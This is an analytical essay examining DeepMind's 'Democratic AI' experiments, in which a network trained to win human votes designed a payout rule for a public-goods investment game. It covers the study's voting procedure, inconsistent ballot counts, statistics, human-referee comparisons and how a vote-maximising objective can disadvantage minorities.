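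HCRM's success is also weaker evidence than the 2006 experiment that people prefer sanctions. The virtual players voted only according to their relative payouts, so the network could not have learned that people like to see free riders punished. It could learn only that withholding money from low contributors left others with more, immediately or in later rounds. Real players might have liked seeing free riders punished, but the study never compared two rules that differed only in the threshold. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues report that choosing HCRM on any of six questions, including which referee was fairer, predicted a vote for it, but answers about which referee was more permissive or lenient did not predict votes. If people had voted for HCRM because it was strict, those answers should have predicted their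 votes too.

### Privacy and transparency

The researchers did not train a version of the network that remembered earlier rounds, so nobody knows how many votes they lost by leaving memory out. The human referees could take earlier rounds into account and still won fewer votes, which suggests that memory does not help a person much in this game, though a trained network might use it better. Without memory, the network learned a rule that the researchers could draw. Balaguer and colleagues write that a similar analysis of their own network would have been impossible if it had had memory.

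Koster and colleagues also see a benefit for privacy, since the network cannot track a player's past contributions. They add that its inputs concern the distribution of contributions rather than the contributions of individuals, which is true only in a narrow sense. The network receives each player's endowment and contribution to set that player's payout, and in an unequal group the endowment alone identifies the head player. The network's lack of memory also doesn't prevent whoever runs the system from keeping records, as the researchers did.

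Outside the game, using endowments could raise greater privacy concerns. An equal split requires no information about individuals, and the libertarian rule uses only their contributions. HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule also require information about how much each person could have given. In the experiment, the computer assigned the endowments, so the exact amounts were available. In most real settings, people would have to reveal their wealth, and they would gain by understating it, since the same contribution would then look more generous.

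The last of the seven questions asked players which referee would be more "transparent or predictable". They chose HCRM over RM and, "perhaps incongruously" in the words of Koster and colleagues, over the strict egalitarian rule. Equal sharing is a very simple rule, and players had already seen ten rounds of it in the tutorial. They may have been thinking about their own payouts, which depend mostly on other people's contributions under equal sharing. They may also have rated the referee they had just voted for highly on every question, since the transparency answers predicted votes too. Either way, the rating is poor evidence that players understood how HCRM worked.

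### Putting the rule into words

Koster and colleagues say that HCRM is more complex than the three fairness rules but that it is "still possible to verbalize". In the earlier preprint, they had called its complexity similar to that of the fairness rules. The journal's wording is more accurate, and a direct attempt shows how far the claim holds. The obvious sentence is: *share the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players gave, and pay nothing to anyone who gave less than half.*

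This sentence is wrong when everyone gives little. If four players with 10 coins each contribute 2, nobody would be paid under it. But the network always pays out the whole fund and treats players with the same endowment and contribution identically, so each must receive a quarter of the fund, or 3.2 coins. The same problem arises with HCMD-zero's rule when endowments are unequal. When the head player gave nothing and the tail players each gave only 2 of their 8 coins, the tail players received 3 coins each, about 94 per cent of the fund between them. The penalty for a low contribution must therefore depend partly on what the others give.

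The half-way mark is also hard to apply to the poorest players. A tail player with 2 coins can give only nothing, half or everything, so the payout for giving one coin depends on what "about half" means.

A better sentence would be: *share the fund according to the fraction of their coins that players gave, but pay very little to anyone who gave much less than the others.* This fits the cases above and is close to DeepMind's summary, in which Koster and colleagues say that the system "especially rewarded" players who made more generous relative contributions. The shares always add up to one, so paying low contributors less means paying generous players more. The sentence would give a voter the general idea of HCRM, but working out an exact payout requires the network or its plots, because "very little" and "much less" are not numbers. Each of the fairness rules, by contrast, fits into one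 sentence that a player could check against the results screen.

A stricter test would be to write down a simple version of HCRM, with numbers, and see whether it wins as many votes when people play under it. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues did something similar in their 2024 resource game, where players preferred the written rule to the network's. This remains untested in the investment game, as does the effect of explaining a rule to players before they experience it. Koster and colleagues point out that people often choose differently when they read about their options than when they learn about them through experience, especially when risk is involved, and that the result might depend on the exact wording of the description.

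## How real players voted

Virtual players chose between two rules by formula, but real players voted after playing ten rounds under each referee. They had up to four minutes to vote. The voting screen showed the two referees with the letters, symbols and colours used in the game, and the instructions stressed that the choice would affect how likely players were to finish the session with the referee they picked. Players then confirmed their choice with a second button.

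### A lottery weighted by votes

A rule's chance of running the last four rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so the majority's choice could lose. If three players chose HCRM, it had a 75 per cent chance, and if only one did, it still had a 25 per cent chance. Koster and colleagues nevertheless describe the vote as a majoritarian election. In DeepMind's summary, they simplify the procedure and write that players voted for A or B and then "played another game with this referee".

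Under the lottery, a vote always moved the odds by 25 percentage points, so even a player who expected to be outnumbered three to one had a reason to choose carefully. Under majority rule with a coin toss for ties, a vote would have mattered only if the other three players had split two to one, in which case it would have moved the odds by 50 points, from a tie to a certain win. Majority rule would therefore have given a stronger incentive in closely divided groups. If each of the other three were equally likely to vote either way, a vote would have moved the odds by 37.5 points on average.

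Koster and colleagues note that players had no opportunity to vote strategically, which means voting for something other than one's favourite to get a better result. This is correct, but the lottery was not the reason. Players would also have had no such opportunity in a plain majority vote between two options, because a vote for the rule one likes less can only help that rule. Strategic voting needs a third option, so that someone whose favourite has no chance can back the second best to keep out the worst.

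Across many groups, HCRM's share of the votes equals the expected share of final blocks played under HCRM. It won about 66 per cent of the votes across 194 groups, so about 128 of those groups would be expected to play their final block under it. The vote share doesn't show how many groups gave HCRM a majority.

Players had little money at stake when they voted. A player who earned one more coin a round under the preferred referee would gain four coins over the last block. One vote raised the chance of getting them by 25 percentage points, so it was worth about one coin. A tail player who earned 7 coins a round would collect about 240 coins in the 34 rounds. If all the rounds counted towards the bonus, a vote was worth only about 3 pence even to a player whose whole £8 came from the bonus. People could therefore vote for the fairer referee, or against one who had annoyed them, at little cost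 to themselves.

### Experiment 2: HCRM against the three fairness rules

In Experiment 2, the computer randomly assigned each group to one of the five endowment conditions and to one rival mechanism to compare with HCRM. About half the groups played under HCRM first. The researchers set the number of players in advance and did not stop early when a result looked good, which would have made false positives more likely.

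The table gives the votes for HCRM in each condition. The counts come from the preprint, where Koster and colleagues list them in full.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 84 of 148 (56.8%) | 92 of 148 (62.2%) | 162 of 372 (43.5%) |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 121 of 172 (70.3%) | 96 of 144 (66.7%) | 172 of 332 (51.8%) |
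| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 93 of 148 (62.8%) | 91 of 156 (58.3%) | 191 of 328 (58.2%) |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 99 of 144 (68.8%) | 92 of 160 (57.5%) | 186 of 364 (51.1%) |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 116 of 164 (70.7%) | 79 of 132 (59.8%) | 240 of 372 (64.5%) |
| All | 513 of 776 (66.1%) | 450 of 740 (60.8%) | 951 of 1,768 (53.8%) |

Koster and colleagues report overall vote shares for HCRM of 66.2, 60.8 and 54.5 per cent, with P below 0.001 for each. HCRM beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules in all five conditions, by margins too large and consistent to be due to chance.

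The vote against the liberal egalitarian rule was much closer. HCRM won 67 more votes than half of the total, and 54 of those came from the groups with equal endowments. In the other four conditions together, it won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 per cent. Koster and colleagues report a reliable win "under moderate inequality", meaning (10, 6, 6, 6) and (10, 8, 8, 8) combined, where HCRM's share was 54.5 per cent. Nearly all of that lead came from (10, 6, 6, 6), and the vote was almost even in (10, 8, 8, 8), which is closer to equality.

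When all players have equal endowments, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay the same amounts, so HCRM's contests against them can be combined. HCRM won 319 of the 504 ballots, or 63.3 per cent. It could not gain votes by taking starting positions into account, since everybody had the same. It differed from the other two rules in how little it returned to players who gave little. This is the closest the study comes to testing that penalty on its own, and voters preferred the stricter rule. In unequal groups, where a rule must also settle how to treat rich and poor, HCRM was hardly more popular than the liberal egalitarian rule, which is taken from Dworkin.

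HCRM may have been less popular than the liberal egalitarian rule under the greatest inequality. It won 43.5 per cent of the vote in (10, 2, 2, 2), compared with 51.8 per cent in (10, 4, 4, 4). Koster and colleagues conclude that the liberal egalitarian rule was an equally good alternative in these two conditions, the most unequal, but they rely on a combined figure of 47.4 per cent, which hides the difference between them.

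In the most unequal groups, head players preferred HCRM by 54 votes to 34, but only 108 of 264 tail players voted for it, according to the bar charts in the journal article (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022). The penalty for low contributions may explain this. A tail player with 2 coins who keeps one gives only half. If the other three players give everything, the liberal egalitarian rule pays that player 3.4 coins, while a rule with a sharp cut-off at half would pay nothing. HCRM's payouts change more gradually than that, but a player with 2 coins can't give slightly less than everything.

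### Two sets of counts

The published numbers for Experiment 2 are inconsistent because the number of ballots varies, although the number of votes for HCRM is always the same.

| Rival of HCRM | Votes for HCRM | Ballots, article's text | Ballots, article's charts | Ballots, preprint's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 | 776 | 776 | 776 |
| Libertarian | 450 | 740 | 716 | 740 |
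| Liberal egalitarian | 951 | 1,744 | 1,744 | 1,768 |

Only the larger figures match the number of participants. Koster and colleagues report 2,508 players in Experiment 2 (740 + 1,768) and 4,776 in the first three experiments (756 + 776 + 740 + 1,768 + 736). With 1,744 in place of 1,768, both sums would be 24 too low. The article's text uses both counts. It gives the vote share in the whole contest with the liberal egalitarian rule as 54.5 per cent, which is 951 out of 1,744. For the two most unequal conditions it gives 47.4 per cent, which is 334 out of 704 and uses the larger count. With the larger count, the overall share is 53.8 per cent.

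Koster and Balaguer's charts have 24 fewer ballots than the preprint's table in the libertarian contest and 24 fewer in the liberal egalitarian one. All the differences are multiples of four, and the charts keep exactly three tail players to each head player, so twelve complete groups are missing. Yet HCRM has the same number of votes in the charts and the table. Either all 48 missing players voted against HCRM, which would be an extraordinary coincidence, or their votes are missing from the records and the table includes the blanks as votes for the rival.

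The second explanation seems more likely. If it is right, 1,768 people took part in the contest with the liberal egalitarian rule and 1,744 of them cast a vote that counts. HCRM's share would then be 54.5 per cent overall and 46.0 per cent in (10, 2, 2, 2), and its share against the libertarian rule would rise from 60.8 to 62.8 per cent. This is an inference from the totals, and a recount of the public data would confirm or refute it. On either count, HCRM wins all three contests but gets less than half the votes in the most unequal groups.

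The article also has smaller errors. Its text gives HCRM's vote share against the strict egalitarian rule as 56.0 to 67.0 per cent across the five conditions, but the counts in the table and charts give 56.8 to 70.7 per cent.

### How certain the wins are

Four players who have just spent twenty rounds together will often vote alike. For example, if the head player stopped contributing under one referee, all four saw the fund shrink. An analysis that treats the 776 votes as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty in the results.

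Koster and colleagues avoided this with a permutation test at the level of the group. If people had no preference between the two rules, each group's votes would have been just as likely to go the other way. The test therefore randomly keeps or swaps each group's votes, so that three votes to one for HCRM may become one to three. Swapping a group's votes together preserves any correlation between them. The test then adds up HCRM's total, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The P value is the proportion of these shuffled totals that are at least as high as the real one.

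Suppose, for example, that three groups vote 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2 for HCRM, giving it 9 of the 12 votes. Swapping can turn the 4 into a 0 and the 3 into a 1, but the tied group stays tied. The possible totals are therefore 9, 7, 5 and 3, all equally likely, so the chance of a 9 is 25 per cent. A test that treated the votes as twelve separate coin tosses would put the chance of 9 or more at only 7 per cent.

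The tests in the journal are one-tailed, so they can detect only a win by HCRM. In the two most unequal conditions the reported P value is 0.897 because HCRM was behind, and about nine in ten shuffled totals were at least as high as its real one. The value doesn't mean that the two rules were almost tied. A two-tailed test, which can detect a difference in either direction, gives about 0.2, and Koster and colleagues report 0.19 in the preprint. They report no test for (10, 2, 2, 2) alone. If every ballot were independent, 162 votes out of 372 would be a significant loss for HCRM, but if group members always voted alike, the result would be well within the range of chance. With 162 out of 352, the loss would not be significant even with independent ballots.

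The test accounts for groups, but the result is still a share of individual ballots. Koster and colleagues don't report how many groups gave HCRM three or four votes, a number the lottery didn't depend on, and the pooled share leaves a wide range of possibilities. HCRM's 951 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule came from 442 groups. If it had received either three votes or none in every group, it would have had a majority in 317. If most groups had tied, it could have had a majority in only 34. Both extremes are unrealistic, and the true number must be somewhere in between. The article therefore doesn't show that most groups preferred HCRM to this rival, which is how a reader might understand "preferred by majority".

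### Experiment 4: human referees

The three fairness rules are fixed formulas. A person might do better by watching how a group plays and adjusting the division. Experiment 4 tested this with 61 human referees, each assigned to a new group of four, for 244 players in all. Each group also played ten rounds under HCRM, with the order balanced across groups, and then voted.

Koster and colleagues used the (10, 4, 4, 4) condition. According to the preprint, this condition and (10, 2, 2, 2) were the hardest for HCRM on average, and the researchers ruled out the second because a tail player with 2 coins has so few choices. In (10, 4, 4, 4), the head player can add the most to the fund but the tail players have the most votes, so a referee has to keep both sides content.

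#### How the referees trained

Referees had to have played the game in an earlier session within about the past year. They completed a tutorial and a quiz of 14 multiple-choice questions about game situations, such as how many coins there were to share out. They then practised for three blocks of ten rounds with virtual players, and after each block they learned how many votes they had won. On the same day or the next, before meeting real players, they took the quiz again and practised for another five rounds. The average score on the second quiz was 94.6 per cent and the lowest was 71.4 per cent, so the referees understood the game. They also had a reason to try, because they were paid £2 a vote, up to £8 from a group of four.

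The researchers also delayed HCRM's decisions, by amounts drawn from people's times in a pilot session. A computer divides the fund at once and a person takes half a minute, so players might have preferred the automatic referee because it was faster. With the delays, HCRM was slower than the human referees, averaging 40 seconds a round against their 33. Slower human referees did not win noticeably more or fewer votes than faster ones, so speed is unlikely to explain the result.

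#### What the players chose

Players preferred HCRM, which won 62.4 per cent of the votes according to the article's text (P < 0.001). The chart shows 138 of 219 votes, or 63.0 per cent, and the preprint gives 63.3 per cent, but the differences are trivial. Players cast only 219 of a possible 244 votes because some dropped out, which affected 18 of the 61 games. In the 43 games that all four players finished, HCRM won 62.2 per cent of the votes.

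Tail players' votes gave HCRM its majority. According to the chart by Koster and Balaguer, 113 of 163 tail players (69 per cent) voted for HCRM, compared with 25 of 56 head players (45 per cent). That pattern matches how the human referees divided the fund. They were less willing than HCRM to give the head player a very small share, and they raised tail players' payouts by less when those players gave generously from the little they had. In general, the referees' divisions depended less than HCRM's on what people contributed.

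One possible cause is that the referees saw how many coins each player contributed, while the network received each contribution as a fraction of the player's endowment. Five coins from a head player who has ten look like more than four from a tail player who has only four, although the head player gave half and the tail player gave everything. Referees who didn't correct for this would have treated head players as generous when they were holding back. Nobody tested whether showing referees the fractions would have helped.

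#### Three practice blocks against 10,000 updates

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues write that the referees' training "precisely mirrors" the network's, except that it had only three episodes. That difference is very large, since the network made 10,000 updates, each based on 512 pairs of games. A referee had 30 rounds of practice and received a single number between 0 and 4 after every ten.

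The network also learned more from each game than a human referee did. Its training calculated how the expected votes would change with each of its weights. A referee who won two votes out of four could not know which of the ten divisions had lost the other two, or whether they were lost because of how the virtual players happened to play. Three such vote counts are hardly enough to improve on a person's existing idea of fairness.

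The referees had the advantage of having played the game themselves, and during practice the program calculated the votes they would win in simulated contests with HCRM, the opponent they were going to meet. Koster and colleagues also regard them as a strong baseline because people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. They have a point, since the network started with no information about sharing and would have done very badly after three blocks. But people's experience is mostly of small groups who know and can talk to each other, and it doesn't include dividing 27.2 coins between four strangers every half minute.

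The votes from Experiment 2 give a better idea of how strong the referees were. In the same endowment condition, the liberal egalitarian rule won 48.2 per cent of the votes against HCRM, while the human referees won about 37 per cent. The comparison is rough because the voters were different people and the groups with referees had more dropouts, but it suggests that a person with an hour's training does worse than a simple formula. A referee who always paid players according to the fraction they gave would probably have come close to a tie with HCRM.

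The experiment therefore shows that HCRM is better than the average briefly trained amateur who decides round by round. It is weaker evidence about what people can design. HCRM was a single rule picked after long optimisation, while each of the 61 referees made a separate attempt. Some of them may well have beaten it, but Koster and colleagues report only the combined vote. A harder test would have let referees practise for days, or asked a panel to write down a rule and revise it after seeing how groups responded.

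### What the voters gave as reasons

After voting and before the last four rounds, players answered seven questions comparing the two referees. They chose which one would lead to better results for everyone, for themselves and for the majority, and which would be fairer, better at encouraging collaboration, more permissive or lenient, and more transparent or predictable.

Players' answers to the second question, about their own gain, were by far the best predictor of their votes. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues report a t statistic of about 26 for these answers, compared with values above 4 for the other answers that predicted votes. They conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

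That fits the payout data, in which relative payout predicted votes in every contest. But the answers are weaker evidence than a t statistic of 26 suggests. Players gave them just after voting, and someone who has just picked referee B will tend to say that B would pay better. They also had to choose A or B, and couldn't say that there was no difference. And the question asked which referee would pay them more in future, which was close to what they had just voted on.

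The largest t statistic for any measure of what players actually received was 5.3, far smaller than the one for their answers. The two aren't strictly comparable, since a larger sample produces a larger t statistic and the analysis of the answers may have covered all the contests at once. Still, the gap is so wide that players must have misjudged their earnings, or their answers must have partly repeated their votes. Both are plausible. A results screen shows one round at a time, and nobody would remember an exact total for twenty rounds. The last few rounds, or one very low payout, could have too much influence on a player's estimate.

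Motives other than gain also played a part. Against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, players favoured HCRM by more than the payouts explained, and Koster and colleagues report that adding players' answers to the analysis accounts for some of this. The answers about fairness, collaboration and the good of the majority are the most likely explanation, but they overlap so much with each other and with the vote that one can't tell which mattered. Testing whether people would vote for a fair rule that cost them money would require contests in which the fairer referee clearly paid the voter less, and the study didn't deliberately set these up.

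### Who voted, and about what

All the voters were crowd workers, and the researchers recorded no personal information about them. This protects the players' privacy, but nobody can say how old, rich or politically minded they were, or whether people on the left and the right voted differently, which matters for a rule about sharing wealth. The virtual players had also learned from people recruited in the same way, so the experiments show that HCRM works with new individuals but not whether it works with a different kind of person.

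The researchers excluded games with missing data from the main results, so people who left early don't appear in them. In Experiment 4, where they counted everyone who voted, at least one player had dropped out in 30 per cent of the games. If players were more likely to leave under one of the two rules, the votes of those who stayed would make that rule look more popular than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't check it from the published figures.

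The setting was narrow in several other ways:

- The players were strangers who could not talk, bargain or propose a rule of their own, and they chose between two options that somebody else had picked.
- They voted on the next four rounds of a game worth a few pounds. People may well judge a rule differently when it will govern their income for years.
- They knew the rules only from playing under them, with no explanation. Ten rounds is enough to learn that giving little pays badly, but hardly enough to learn a rule with a threshold in any detail, so a vote for HCRM was a vote for how ten rounds had gone.
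- The researchers who collected and analysed the data knew which groups were in which condition. This matters less here than in many experiments, because a computer ran the game and counted the votes.

The players also didn't know whether a referee was a person or a neural network. This made for a clean comparison of the divisions, but no real government could introduce such a rule without people learning where it came from. Koster and colleagues accept that players who knew might have preferred a human referee simply for being human. They also cite research showing that people often trust algorithms over people on tasks that seem too complex for a person, so knowing could have shifted votes either way. A version of Experiment 4 that labeled the referees would have answered this with little extra work.

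No independent team seems to have repeated the votes by October 2026. Balaguer and colleagues came closest to a replication when they tested HCMD-zero, but they had all worked on Democratic AI, and HCMD-zero was a newly trained network, not HCRM itself.

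## Minorities under a vote-maximising objective

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had toured the United States, made the phrase "tyranny of the majority" famous in *Democracy in America* (1835). He worried that people wronged by a majority have nowhere to appeal, because the majority forms public opinion, elects the legislature and sits on the jury. John Stuart Mill used the phrase in *On Liberty* (1859) and added that a majority can oppress people through social pressure as well as through law. Neither rejected democracy, but both wanted limits on what the winners of a vote may do to the losers.

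The worry applies especially to Democratic AI because its training rewards only votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method may inherit democracy's "tendency to enfranchise the many at the expense of the few". They consider the problem "less acute" in the investment game because they chose endowments that resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. For more general use, they suggest adding terms to the objective that protect minorities, much as laws often do. In the preprint's supplement, they add that there are "no straightforward solutions". They mention hard or soft constraints that would encourage fairness or protect specific groups, but say they are neither for nor against using them. They did not train a network with such a constraint.

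The researchers' reason for worrying less about majority tyranny rules out only one form of it, in which a rich majority exploits a poor minority. It doesn't protect the head player, whom the tail players outnumber three to one in every unequal group. It also depends on the endowments the researchers chose, so it may not hold for groups in which the poor are a minority.

### How much the loser loses

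The voting formula uses the difference between a player's summed relative payouts under two rules to calculate the probability that the player votes for one over the other. Suppose a new rule raises this sum by 2 for three players and cuts it by 5 for the fourth. Each of the first three players votes for the new rule with a probability of 94 per cent and the fourth almost never does, so the expected number of votes is 2.83. Another rule raises the sum by 0.5 for all four players. Each then votes for it with a probability of 67 per cent, so the expected number is 2.67. Training would therefore favour the first rule, which harms the fourth player.

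With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4) and the head player as the loser, the three tail players gain 8 coins each over ten rounds and the head player loses 50, so the group's total payout falls by 26 coins. Under the other rule, it rises by 11. The objective therefore favours a rule that leaves less money to share and shares it less evenly.

Once a player's loss is large, increasing it further hardly reduces the rule's expected votes. The table starts with an undecided player and shows how many expected votes the rule loses for each further point the player loses.

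| Loss in summed relative payout | Chance of a vote for the rule | Votes lost by the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 19.8% | 0.302 |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0.141 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.003 |

A cut of 50 would lose less than a thousandth of a vote more than a cut of 5. In practice, the size of the cut is limited because payouts cannot fall below zero. If everyone contributes everything under the liberal egalitarian rule in (10, 4, 4, 4), the head player's relative payouts add up to 8.8 over ten rounds, so no rival rule could cut them by more than 8.8.

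The shape of the curve favours concentrating losses and spreading gains. Taking 4 points from one undecided player lowers the expected number of votes by 0.50, while taking 1 point from each of four undecided players lowers it by 1.21. Giving 4 points to four undecided players adds the most votes when each gets one. The gradient for compensating a player who has already lost heavily is also close to zero. Returning one point to a player who has lost 5 raises the expected vote by 0.003, about as much as giving an undecided player an extra 0.008 points.

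Real ballots share this property with the formula, since a voter who loses a little and a voter who loses everything each cast one vote against the rule.

### What protected the head player

A rule can win 75 per cent of the votes in the investment game without any head player's support. HCRM's highest share against any fairness rule, in any condition, was 70.7 per cent, so its vote shares alone can't show whether the minority accepted it. Most head players in (10, 2, 2, 2) preferred HCRM to the liberal egalitarian rule, although most tail players did not. Against the human referees, a little under half of the head players voted for HCRM.

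Head players therefore didn't reject HCRM as a group, at least in these two contests. But a head player who prefers HCRM to the liberal egalitarian rule may still think both take too much.

The most likely reason HCRM didn't treat the head player worse is that the other players needed the head player's money. The head player holds 10 of the group's 22 coins in (10, 4, 4, 4) and 10 of its 16 coins in (10, 2, 2, 2), and can keep them all. Assuming the tail players contribute everything either way, a rule can return all 10 coins to a head player who contributes them and still pay each tail player 2 more coins a round than if the head player had contributed nothing.

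| Endowments | Head player's share of the group's coins | Gain per tail player and round, relative to endowment |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 45.5% | 0.50 |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 35.7% | 0.33 |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 29.4% | 0.25 |

Even the smallest gain in the last column adds up to 2.5 over ten rounds, which would give the rule about 97 per cent of the tail players' votes. Training a network to win those votes therefore favours rules that keep the head player contributing. By contrast, the rational mechanism, RM, neglected the head player and lost to HCRM.

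This protection is more like bargaining power than a right. The objective rewards paying the head player just enough to keep them contributing, and that amount depends on how readily people withdraw. In (10, 4, 4, 4), if everyone contributes everything and the pot is shared equally, the head player receives 8.8 coins, 1.2 fewer than the 10 they could have kept. Real head players often kept contributing anyway. A network trained on imitations of them can learn how much it can take before they stop, so their willingness to keep contributing may reduce what they are paid.

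### A minority with nothing to withhold

Reversing the endowments shows how much leverage matters. Suppose one player has 2 coins a round and the other three have 10 each. If everyone contributes everything, the fund is 51.2 coins, and both the strict egalitarian and the liberal egalitarian rule pay each player 12.8.

Now suppose a rule pays nothing to the player with the smallest endowment. That player soon stops contributing, which shrinks the fund by only 3.2 coins, to 48. The other three receive 16 coins each. Their relative payouts rise by 0.32 a round, or 3.2 over ten rounds, and the formula gives the new rule 2.97 of the four votes. The poor player now has 2 coins a round instead of 12.8.

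The designer network could learn something very close to this rule, because it receives everyone's endowment and can push a player's share almost to zero. Whether it would is unknown, because all its training groups had one player with 10 coins and three with equal endowments of 10 or less, and none had a single poor player among richer ones. The pilot sessions included groups with endowments of (10, 9, 8, 3), but those records were used to train the virtual players. Training the designer network on such groups would directly test the worry about minorities without changing the method.

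Groups with a poor minority are common. In most rich countries, better-off people outnumber those who are too ill to work or who belong to a small, poor ethnic group, and could often manage without their labour. The game also leaves out people with no endowment, because relative contributions and the voting formula both divide by a player's endowment and are undefined when it is zero.

The three tail players also had the same endowment and earned money in the same way, so they would often want the same rule. Disadvantaged people outside the game include tenants and homeowners, pensioners and young parents, and a majority might well include some of them at the expense of others.

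### Why a poor majority doesn't take everything

Economists studying taxes met the leverage argument long before Democratic AI. In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, Meltzer and Richard (1981) asked what limits redistribution when most voters earn less than the average. They began with a different idea of Tocqueville's, that the size of government depends on how many people can vote and how wealth is distributed. A few people earn a great deal, so the mean income is higher than the median, the income of the person in the middle. The median voter therefore gains from a flat tax that the government returns in equal sums. Meltzer and Richard objected that this "explains too much", since it gives the median voter no reason to stop raising the tax before all incomes are equal.

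In their model, the median voter doesn't choose a higher tax rate because people work less when taxes rise. Each person has a given productivity and divides the day between work and leisure, and those with very low productivity live on the transfer alone. Voters know this, and that the government can hand out only what it collects. When the tax rate rises a little, the median voter receives an equal share of the extra revenue but pays more tax on their own income, while the average income falls. The median voter prefers the rate at which the gain and the loss from a further rise are equal.

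The rate depends mainly on two numbers. One is *m*, the mean income divided by the median voter's income. The other is η, the percentage by which the mean income falls when the fraction of earnings that people keep falls by 1 per cent. If the transfers themselves don't affect how much people work, the median voter's favourite tax rate is

*t* = (*m* − 1) / (*m* − 1 + *m* × η).

If η is 0.5, the tax rate is 50 per cent when the mean is twice the median, as it is for the endowments (10, 2, 2, 2). The rate is 35 per cent when the ratio is 1.375, as for (10, 4, 4, 4), and zero when the mean and median are equal. If η is 0, so that people work just as hard whatever the tax, the rate is 100 per cent for any *m* above 1.

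The rich in this model have only one protection, which the head player also has. The majority leaves them part of their income because they would otherwise produce less. If a group worked just as much regardless of taxes, the majority would take all of its income.

Most of the differences between the model and the game make the model gentler. Everybody in the model faces the same tax rate and receives the same transfer, so the majority can't write a special rule for one kind of person, as the designer network can by using endowments. Voters in the model also foresee the effect of taxes on work, while players in the game had to discover it in ten rounds. Meltzer and Richard also point out that under majority rule almost everyone would like a different tax rate from the one that wins, because only the decisive voter gets exactly what he or she wants.

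The model has a mixed record as a description of real governments. It predicts that governments redistribute more where incomes are more unequal. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* reports little support for this in data from the US states between 1979 and 1991, and *Inequality and the size of US state government* (Luo, 2021) also states that state-level data reject it. *On the Size of U.S. Government* is more favourable. It extends the model to people who save and vote repeatedly, matches it to the postwar American economy, and predicts total transfers of about the right size.

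The failures may be due more to how states work than to the model's logic. Real elections are rarely about a single tax rate, poorer people often vote less, and courts, parties and lobbyists all affect whether a majority's wishes become law. The designer network has no such intermediaries between it and its simulated voters, so the model could describe the network better than it describes a government.

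### Three people and nine coins

Incentives matter less when the sum to be shared is fixed, but majority voting then has a further problem, because its choices can go in a circle. Suppose three people must divide 9 coins, and each votes for whichever division gives him or her more. The division (5, 4, 0) gives 5 coins to the first person, 4 to the second and none to the third. It loses to (0, 5, 4), because the second and third people both gain. That division loses to (4, 0, 5), which the first and third people prefer. And (4, 0, 5) loses to (5, 4, 0), which the first and second people prefer.

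An equal split has the same problem, since (3, 3, 3) also loses to (5, 4, 0). Two people can always do better by taking coins from a third who has some, so no division beats all the others. Whoever happens to be outside the last majority ends up with nothing.

A vote-maximising designer in this situation would learn only the best answer to the rival it trains against. Against (5, 4, 0), the cheapest way to win two votes is to pay the second and third people, because the first would want more than 5 coins. The person who does best under the rival rule therefore loses out under the new one. This means the researchers' choice of rival can influence who loses. Even if the network beats its rival every time, a third rule may beat the network's rule just as easily.

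Training the network against copies of itself wouldn't solve the problem, because it could cycle through the same rules indefinitely. Balaguer and colleagues saw no sign of this in HCMD-zero, whose later versions beat the earlier ones, and Koster and colleagues found no cycles in their tournament of fairness rules.

One reason is that the rules in these projects treat players alike. When endowments and contributions are equal, the network has to split the fund equally, so it can't produce a division like (5, 4, 0).

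Equal treatment protects only players the network can't tell apart. "Pay nothing to the player with the most coins" applies the same formula to everyone, but everyone knows who will lose. In the experiments, the endowments distinguished one head player from three identical tail players. When all four contribute the same fraction, only the head player's share remains to be decided, which gives a majority little opportunity to break up and re-form. With endowments like (10, 8, 5, 3), which the researchers used in some pilot sessions, the network could tell all four players apart, favour any three of them, and change the three whenever that won more votes. The lack of cycles in the tournament is good news about the fairness rules, but it doesn't show that a more flexible network with more varied voters would avoid cycles.

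Tacchetti and colleagues note that voting systems based on ranked preferences always leave room for strategic behaviour unless the designer accepts some other drawback, such as restricted options, dictatorship or cycles of preference. Democratic AI restricts players to a choice between two rules, which the researchers select.

### Averaging people's preferences instead

A designer could try to avoid outright winners and losers by averaging people's preferences. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They estimated a preference vector for each participant, a list of the weights the person gives to features such as age, and suggested that a car should follow the average of all the vectors.

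Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what this does to a minority. They imagine two groups, each unanimous, and look only at the cases that the groups would decide differently. All preference vectors have the same length, and the angle between two of them measures disagreement, from 0 degrees for identical views to 180 degrees for opposite views on everything. At 90 degrees, the groups disagree on half of all cases.

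A minority of 30 per cent wins a share of the disputes equal to the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. This share is generally not 30 per cent. The table gives it for four levels of disagreement.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 30 per cent minority |
|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 29.6% |
| 90 degrees | 25.8% |
| 150 degrees | 12.5% |
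| 170 degrees | 4.3% |

Averaging gives the minority nearly proportional influence when the groups almost agree, but very little when they are far apart. Two arrows that point in almost opposite directions mostly cancel out, and the average follows the longer one, which belongs to the larger group. Feffer (2023) writes in a plain-language summary of the paper that the minority's share may be close to zero when the groups are almost diametrically opposed.

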